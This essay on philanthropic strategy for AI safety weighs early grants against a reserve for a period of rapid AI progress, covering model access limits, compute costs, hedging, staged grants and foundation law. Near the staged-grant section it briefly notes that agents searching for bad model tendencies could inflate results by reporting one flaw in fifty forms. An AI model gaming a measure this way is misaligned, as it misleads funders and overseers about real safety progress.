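Saving everything and giving almost everything can both turn out very badly. Giving between $2 billion and $5 billion achieves at least about two-thirds of the best result in every column. A donor who was confident that *n* is 0.5 should still save everything. The argument for giving an amount in this range therefore depends on not knowing *n*, and it would weaken if someone measured *n*.

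The donor can also avoid some of the loss by spreading early gifts over several years. If other donors give $1 billion in each of three early years, the best total at *n* = 0.7 rises from $2 billion to about $4.4 billion, or roughly $1.5 billion a year, ignoring investment growth between those years. The new total happens to fall within Manifund's range of 30 to 50%.

Uncertainty about dates supports the same conclusion, as in Dickens's example of a singularity in five or ten years. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* adds that work aimed at an early deadline also builds a research community that can turn to other problems if AI takes longer, and that some work for later deadlines also has to begin now.

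### What the formula leaves out

Using the average of each input can give the wrong result when the inputs are correlated. Suppose there are two equally likely futures. In one, AI advances very fast, the reserve grows 19-fold, and the donor has only a 10% chance of using it in time. In the other, the reserve doesn't grow, but the chance is 90%. The averages are *G* = 10 and *p* = 0.5, as in the worked case, but the average of *p* × *G* is 1.4 instead of 5, and the result at *n* = 0.5 drops from 3.9 to 1.1. A donor who invests in AI should work out each future separately before averaging.

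The formula also gives early research the same value whether or not AI labor proves useful. If agents are untrustworthy or arrive too late, other donors' reserves won't buy useful AI labor either, and the only research available will be what people did earlier. Early grants are worth most in those cases, so the formula is somewhat biased toward waiting.

The value of research done in one year also depends on research done in other years. Early work can make later money more useful by showing agents which problems to attack, but it can also become worthless if agents could later redo it in an afternoon. The formula leaves out anything a donor learns along the way. It also assigns no value to money left over after the danger has passed, and that omission matters a lot to a donor who shares MacAskill's interest in reaching one of the best futures.

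Finally, *s* depends on what other donors decide, and they may be making the same calculation. If a large funder announces that it is saving $10 billion for crunch time, others may give sooner and leave the later period to it. If several funders each assume that someone else will pay for the early years, they could all save, leaving good organizations without money that all of them wanted those organizations to have.

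## Holding the reserve and releasing it

A reserve is useful only if the donor can quickly turn it into finished work. On 80,000 Hours, Cotra and Wiblin discussed whether her employer's best plan might be to hold billions of dollars until crunch time and then spend them very fast on computing.

Cotra thought AI companies might refuse to sell their best models to an outside buyer, or might charge more than even a rich foundation could pay, because a chip that serves a customer can't also help build the next model. She was also unsure how keen the companies would be to help with work like biodefense or moral philosophy, since few customers pay for it.

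### Which models outsiders can buy

For a while, most buyers could not get several of the best models of 2026. In June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale but limited Claude Mythos 5, which has the same underlying abilities and fewer safeguards, to selected users. It was working on a program to give more vetted users access but had no clear timeline (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). In September it released Mythos 5.1, again only to vetted partners in areas like cybersecurity and the life sciences (Axios, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

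Governments can also cut off access to AI models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an order received on June 12 barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic turned off both models for every customer that day, but its other models kept working. Two weeks later, the government let a small group of US cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). Fable 5 became available again at the end of June.

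OpenAI and Google also started with restricted releases. OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to users whom the US government had selected (*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*), then released it broadly on July 9 (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). On October 28 Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which an independent evaluator ranked first in the world. At first, only selected cybersecurity defenders could use it (Franzen, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot*, 2026). It went on general sale on November 10 (Franzen, *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now publicly available*, 2026).

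| Model | Who could use it during the restriction | Wait for general access |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, after the June order | Nobody outside Anthropic | 18 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Users the US government selected | About two weeks |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Selected cybersecurity defenders | 13 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 and 5.1 | Vetted partners | Still restricted in September |

Two weeks matter little in an ordinary year, but they are 15% of a three-month buying window. Cybersecurity firms usually got access first, so a funder should try to get its grantees onto these lists well before crunch time. Grantees outside the United States face an extra risk from orders like the one in June. Filters on public models could also be a problem. Anthropic says many users find Fable's safeguards too broad, and the public model might refuse to help a grantee working on defenses against hacking.

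These delays were short partly because the companies compete closely and want to sell. Cotra expects both to still be true at the start of crunch time. The 2026 record provides little evidence of what a company would do if it had a large lead and didn't need the revenue. But further government delays seem likely. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Anthropic has agreed to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release.

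### What computing costs

Chip rents have risen a lot. Renting an H100, an Nvidia AI chip that came out in 2022, on a one-year contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Chips for rent at short notice had sold out, and customers who had them would not give them up. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that by early September an H100 cost $3.28 an hour on one trading platform, up 22% in a month. The newer B200 cost $6.75. By late November the B200 cost $9.52, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), though some of that increase may come from a different way of measuring.

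The cost of a finished piece of work can fall even while the rent on computing rises. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A unit of computing therefore supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If the rent on that unit rose 40% over the same period, a piece of work would still cost about a fifth less.

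Model prices haven't followed rents so far. Anthropic kept Fable 5.1 at its predecessor's base price and charged 75% less for rereading text the model had already processed, and Fable 5.2 is cheaper still. Prices could start rising quickly in crunch time, since the companies would be bidding for the same chips.

### Protecting the reserve against high prices

Cotra's simplest remedy is to own shares that tend to rise when computing gets expensive, such as Nvidia's. Suppose a donor has $600 million in cash and the price of computing triples. The cash now buys only a third as much computing. If half the money had been in AI shares that doubled, the donor would have $900 million, enough to buy half as much as before. The shares would have to rise fivefold, to $1.5 billion, to offset the price increase fully.

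Share prices depend on what investors expect companies to earn over many years, so they can fall while the price of renting computing rises. The fund Situational Awareness lost 65% between July and September 2026, partly because it had borrowed money, and H100 rental prices rose 22% in one month of that period. A donor whose reserve was invested this way and who needed to buy computing that September would have had less money and faced higher prices.

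A futures contract follows rents more directly. It fixes a price today for a later date, and the buyer gains if the market price ends up higher. CME Group (2026), which runs large futures exchanges, planned to launch contracts on H100 and B200 rents on October 5, subject to regulatory review. Each contract covers 730 chip-hours, or one chip for a month (CME Group, *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts*, 2026). A funder that expects to rent H100s for 10 million hours would need about 13,700 contracts. If the rent rose from $3 to $6 an hour, the computing would cost $30 million more and the contracts would gain about the same amount.

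That only works if the index matches what the funder pays. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October one index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. The contracts also don't cover what an AI company charges for its best model. A new market may be too thin for a buyer who wants to protect hundreds of millions of dollars.

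Cotra's more extreme option is to buy chips, rent them to businesses in normal times and take them back for safety research in crunch time. This protects against shortages as well as high prices, provided the rental contracts let the owner reclaim the chips at short notice. Customers would probably want a discount for accepting that condition. The scale is also a problem, because using $600 million worth of computing in six months at $9.52 per chip-hour would take about 14,400 chips running nonstop, which means owning or leasing a substantial data center.

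The owner also needs a model to run. Developers release some models for download but usually keep the best ones on their own systems. Cotra therefore thinks a funder might have to make deals with AI companies in advance.

A useful agreement would say which models the funder's grantees can use, how soon after the company's own researchers they get them, how much computing the company will reserve, and at what maximum price. It should also cover research that public filters block. The main weakness is that the agreement would be hard to enforce. If computing became worth ten times the agreed price, the company might prefer to break the contract and pay damages, and a court case would outlast crunch time. No contract would have kept Fable 5 running on the evening of June 12. Grantees who depend on a company's goodwill may also hesitate to publish findings that embarrass it.

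| Remedy | Helps if prices rise | Helps if companies won't sell |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | Partly | No |
| Computing futures | Yes, for chip rents | No |
| Owned chips | Yes | Only with a good model to run on them |
| Access agreements | Yes, if they cap the price | Yes, unless the company or a government stops them |

A funder would be safer having agreements with two or three companies instead of one, and grantees who can switch models within a day. The funder can test this now by having each grantee switch models once a year.

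### Testing what agents can take over

Cotra thinks a funder should regularly check how much of its grantees' work AI can do, push them to automate what they can, and be ready to spend heavily wherever automation works. For example, if AI turned out to be very good at mathematics, she would consider moving technical grants toward more mathematical research.

Cotra also suggests that funders track their spending on AI inference separately, so they can check whether its share of grants is growing at a sensible rate. Suppose that share is 2% today and a funder wants it to be 50% when crunch time starts. It would have to grow by about 70% a year if crunch time is six years away, or almost triple every year if it is three years away. She also wants AI companies to gradually raise the share of their computing that goes to safety, because large organizations are bad at sudden changes.

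The share is only a rough guide, since a grantee can double its AI bill without getting more done. The funder could run a better test by taking a dozen projects that grantees recently finished, giving agents the same starting material, and having experts compare the results without knowing who produced them. The cost of the agents' work should include the time people spend setting it up and checking it. Repeating the test every six months would show whether agents are improving at the work the funder pays for.

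### Grants that grow with the evidence

One proposal from within the field would let a funder go from a small trial to a very large purchase in a few steps. It applies to research that a team can expand mainly by buying more computing power.

1. The funder gives a team about $5 million for a year, with $2 million for salaries and overhead and $3 million for computing. Before starting, they agree on what evidence would justify more money. Usually this is a graph with spending on one axis and a measure of safety on the other.
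2. If the results are good enough, the funder quickly adds $14 million, of which $10 million is for computing and $4 million for the team. The next milestone might be four more points on the graph with little or no sign of diminishing returns.
3. If the curve holds up, the funder adds $108 million, with $100 million for computing. This could come only a few months after the second grant.
4. The team publishes its methods in enough detail for others to use, and may help AI companies adopt them. If returns are still good, spending could go to $1 billion.

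The measure might be the number of clearly different, seriously bad tendencies an automated search finds in a model, with human experts judging a sample. The proposal describes control research as the most promising area, because one group of agents can attack a safeguard while another improves it, and each side's success is easy to count. It describes success in conceptual research as much less certain, and predicts that many first-stage grants there will fail.

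A funder risks only $5 million on an idea that doesn't work. If 20 teams get the first grant, five get the second and two get the third, the total is $386 million, and more than half of it goes to the two methods with the best evidence. Publicly promising later money also matters, because few people will plan a $100 million project if they think no funder would consider one.

Teams could improve the measure without making AI safer. For example, agents told to find bad tendencies could report the same one in fifty slightly different forms. The proposal accepts this risk on the grounds that if teams game every measure, the funder has learned something and should stop the program. That is a fair answer if someone notices the gaming. By the third stage, though, the team has staff who depend on the next grant, and the grantmaker wants a success to show for the first two stages. The funder should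 pay an outside group to judge the results with a second measure that the team never sees, much as Chen and colleagues hid one benchmark from their agents.

The third grant also leaves little money for human review. At $4 per agent-hour, $100 million buys 25 million agent-hours. Even if the whole $8 million for other costs went to reviewers at $150 an hour, each hour of review would have to cover about 470 agent-hours. At $22 per agent-hour, which includes the computing for experiments, each would have to cover about 85. So the third grant suits only work that software can mostly check.

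Funders have adopted parts of this approach. Coefficient Giving now makes larger grants, requires fewer approvals and pays for many grantees' AI use. No large funder appears to have publicly promised to follow a successful $5 million trial with $100 million.

### Who can approve the money

Ordinary grantmaking procedures are too slow for a billion-dollar purchase in crunch time, and Cotra did not know what should replace them. She thought the decision would be easiest if AI were already doing much of the foundation's own work. Her team of 45 might then be able to do the work of 1,000 people, and staff would know from experience how good the AI agents were.

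Cotra's own experience suggests that people can speed up a lot in an emergency. When Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, hundreds of people lost grants that its foundation had promised them. Cotra, who had never made a grant before, made about 50 in roughly six weeks, though she said she couldn't look into any of them very deeply. Many of those people had already persuaded one funder, so this was easier than finding good projects from scratch.

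A funder can do more of the thinking before crunch time. In 2023 Cotra wrote a narrow request for tests of AI agents, describing the properties she wanted and giving good and bad examples. It led to $25 million in grants. A foundation could write similar requests now for the AI labor it expects to buy, so that it would then only have to check whether a proposal fits one of them.

Fear of a false alarm could still delay the decision. Suppose a dollar spent in a real crunch time is worth 1, and a dollar left over afterwards is worth nothing. A dollar spent on a false alarm still buys some useful research, worth 0.3. If the donor holds it through the false alarm, it will be worth 1 in the real crunch time later. With a probability *P* that the alarm is real, spending is better when

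*P + 0.3 × (1 − P) > 1 − P*

which is true when *P* is above 41%. The donor doesn't have to be nearly certain. Releasing the money in parts makes the decision easier still. If the first signal releases a tenth of the reserve, a false alarm costs only 7% of the reserve's value.

### If the donor changes their mind

Donors can lose interest in a cause, come under pressure from family or business partners, or find reasons to keep the money. If the chance of this is 5% each year, it is 14% over three years and 40% over ten.

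According to Forethought, MacAskill and Davidson discuss this risk and how donors could limit it by irrevocably handing control to independent foundations with binding constitutions. Such a constitution is difficult to write. If it limits the money only to AI safety, later trustees can stretch that purpose to cover almost anything. If it names particular research methods, trustees may have to pay for work that has become useless. Trustees' values can also change.

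The constitution could instead fix the purpose and the spending deadline but leave the methods open. It could also let the trustees sell AI shares without asking the donor, who may have business reasons to keep them.

US law limits how slowly some donors can give. A private foundation ordinarily has to pay out about 5% of its investment assets each year, and each year's amount is due by the end of the following year. It owes a 30% tax on any shortfall. Reasonable running costs for its charitable work count toward the 5%. Federal law sets no minimum for donor-advised funds or for money that donors keep in their own name.

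| Where the donor keeps the money | Minimum payout | Election spending | Who has legal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own account or company | None | Allowed, within campaign finance law | The donor |
| Private foundation | About 5% of investment assets a year | Not allowed | The foundation's board |
| Donor-advised fund | None | Not allowed | The charity that runs the fund |

A foundation that receives $1 billion in January 2027 would have to pay out roughly $100 million by the end of 2029 if its investments didn't grow. That is 10%, twice the 5% in MacAskill's draft. If the investments grew tenfold, the minimum would soon reach $500 million a year. A foundation can usually meet the requirement by giving to a donor-advised fund, so the rule limits saving less than it seems to. But donor-advised funds normally make grants to charities, so the donor would need a charity ready to buy the computing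 and run the agents.

### An illustrative plan for $1 billion

The plan below is an illustration, and all its amounts and thresholds are guesses. The donor has $1 billion in liquid assets at the start of 2027, cares mainly about preventing a catastrophe and doesn't know when crunch time will start.

| Use | Amount | When |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations, senior staff and protective equipment | $230 million | 2027 to 2029 |
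| Policy and election work, from the donor's own account | $30 million | Before November 2028 |
| Tests, reviewers and access agreements | $40 million | Mostly 2027 |
| AI labor trials | $100 million | 2027 to 2029 |
| Reserve | $600 million | When the conditions below are met |

The donor gives 40% before the end of 2029, in the middle of the range that Manifund recommends. The $100 million for trials could pay for ten first-stage grants of $5 million and three second-stage grants of $14 million, with $8 million left for outside judges and the donor's own tests.

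The reserve holds $300 million in short-term government bonds, $200 million in a broad mix of AI shares bought without borrowing, and $100 million in chips or computing futures. If the prices of computing, AI shares and the chips or futures all tripled, the reserve would be worth $1.2 billion and buy as much computing as $400 million does today. A reserve entirely in bonds would buy half as much. If AI shares instead fell 65% and the chips or futures lost half their value, $420 million would remain.

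Three named people run the release, and any two of them can approve up to $60 million within three days. Larger amounts need approval from the full board within two weeks. An outside reviewer can stop payments for a kind of work but can't start them.

| Decision | What the donor would have to see | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Speed up | In two half-yearly tests in a row, agents match people on at least eight of twelve finished projects, for under a quarter of the full cost | Release $60 million for that kind of work, then more each month while audits stay clean |
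| Speed up at once | Two leading companies report, or their staff credibly disclose, that AI does most of their research | Put every third-stage grant that is ready to the board |
| Slow down | Audits find serious errors in over 5% of results, or scores improve on the agreed measure but not on the hidden one | Pause that kind of work and continue the rest |
| Stop waiting | By the end of 2029 none of the ten trials has earned a second grant, or grantees have lost access to any model within six months of the best | Give the reserve to existing organizations over two years |
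| Stop waiting | Other funders already pay for more AI labor than the available reviewers can check | Move the money to reviewers and to work nobody else funds |
| Last date | The end of 2032 | Start giving away whatever is left |

If the window lasts only six months, the plan would leave about $210 million unspent. The trials cost about $2.8 million a month on average. If spending on AI labor starts at that rate and doubles every month, it totals only $175 million over the six months. Two third-stage grants that are ready to approve would add $216 million. The donor could reduce the unspent amount by running larger trials in 2027, before knowing whether they work, or by agreeing in advance to give any leftover money to organizations that can use it immediately.

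Other donors should adjust these amounts to their circumstances. A donor who expects crunch time in 2027 or 2028 should move much of the reserve into early purchases and trials. A donor who funds a field that new donors are likely to ignore could hold more in reserve, and set a later deadline for spending it if the work will still matter after the most dangerous period. A donor with $1 million can skip most of this plan and give the money to a group that already runs such trials.
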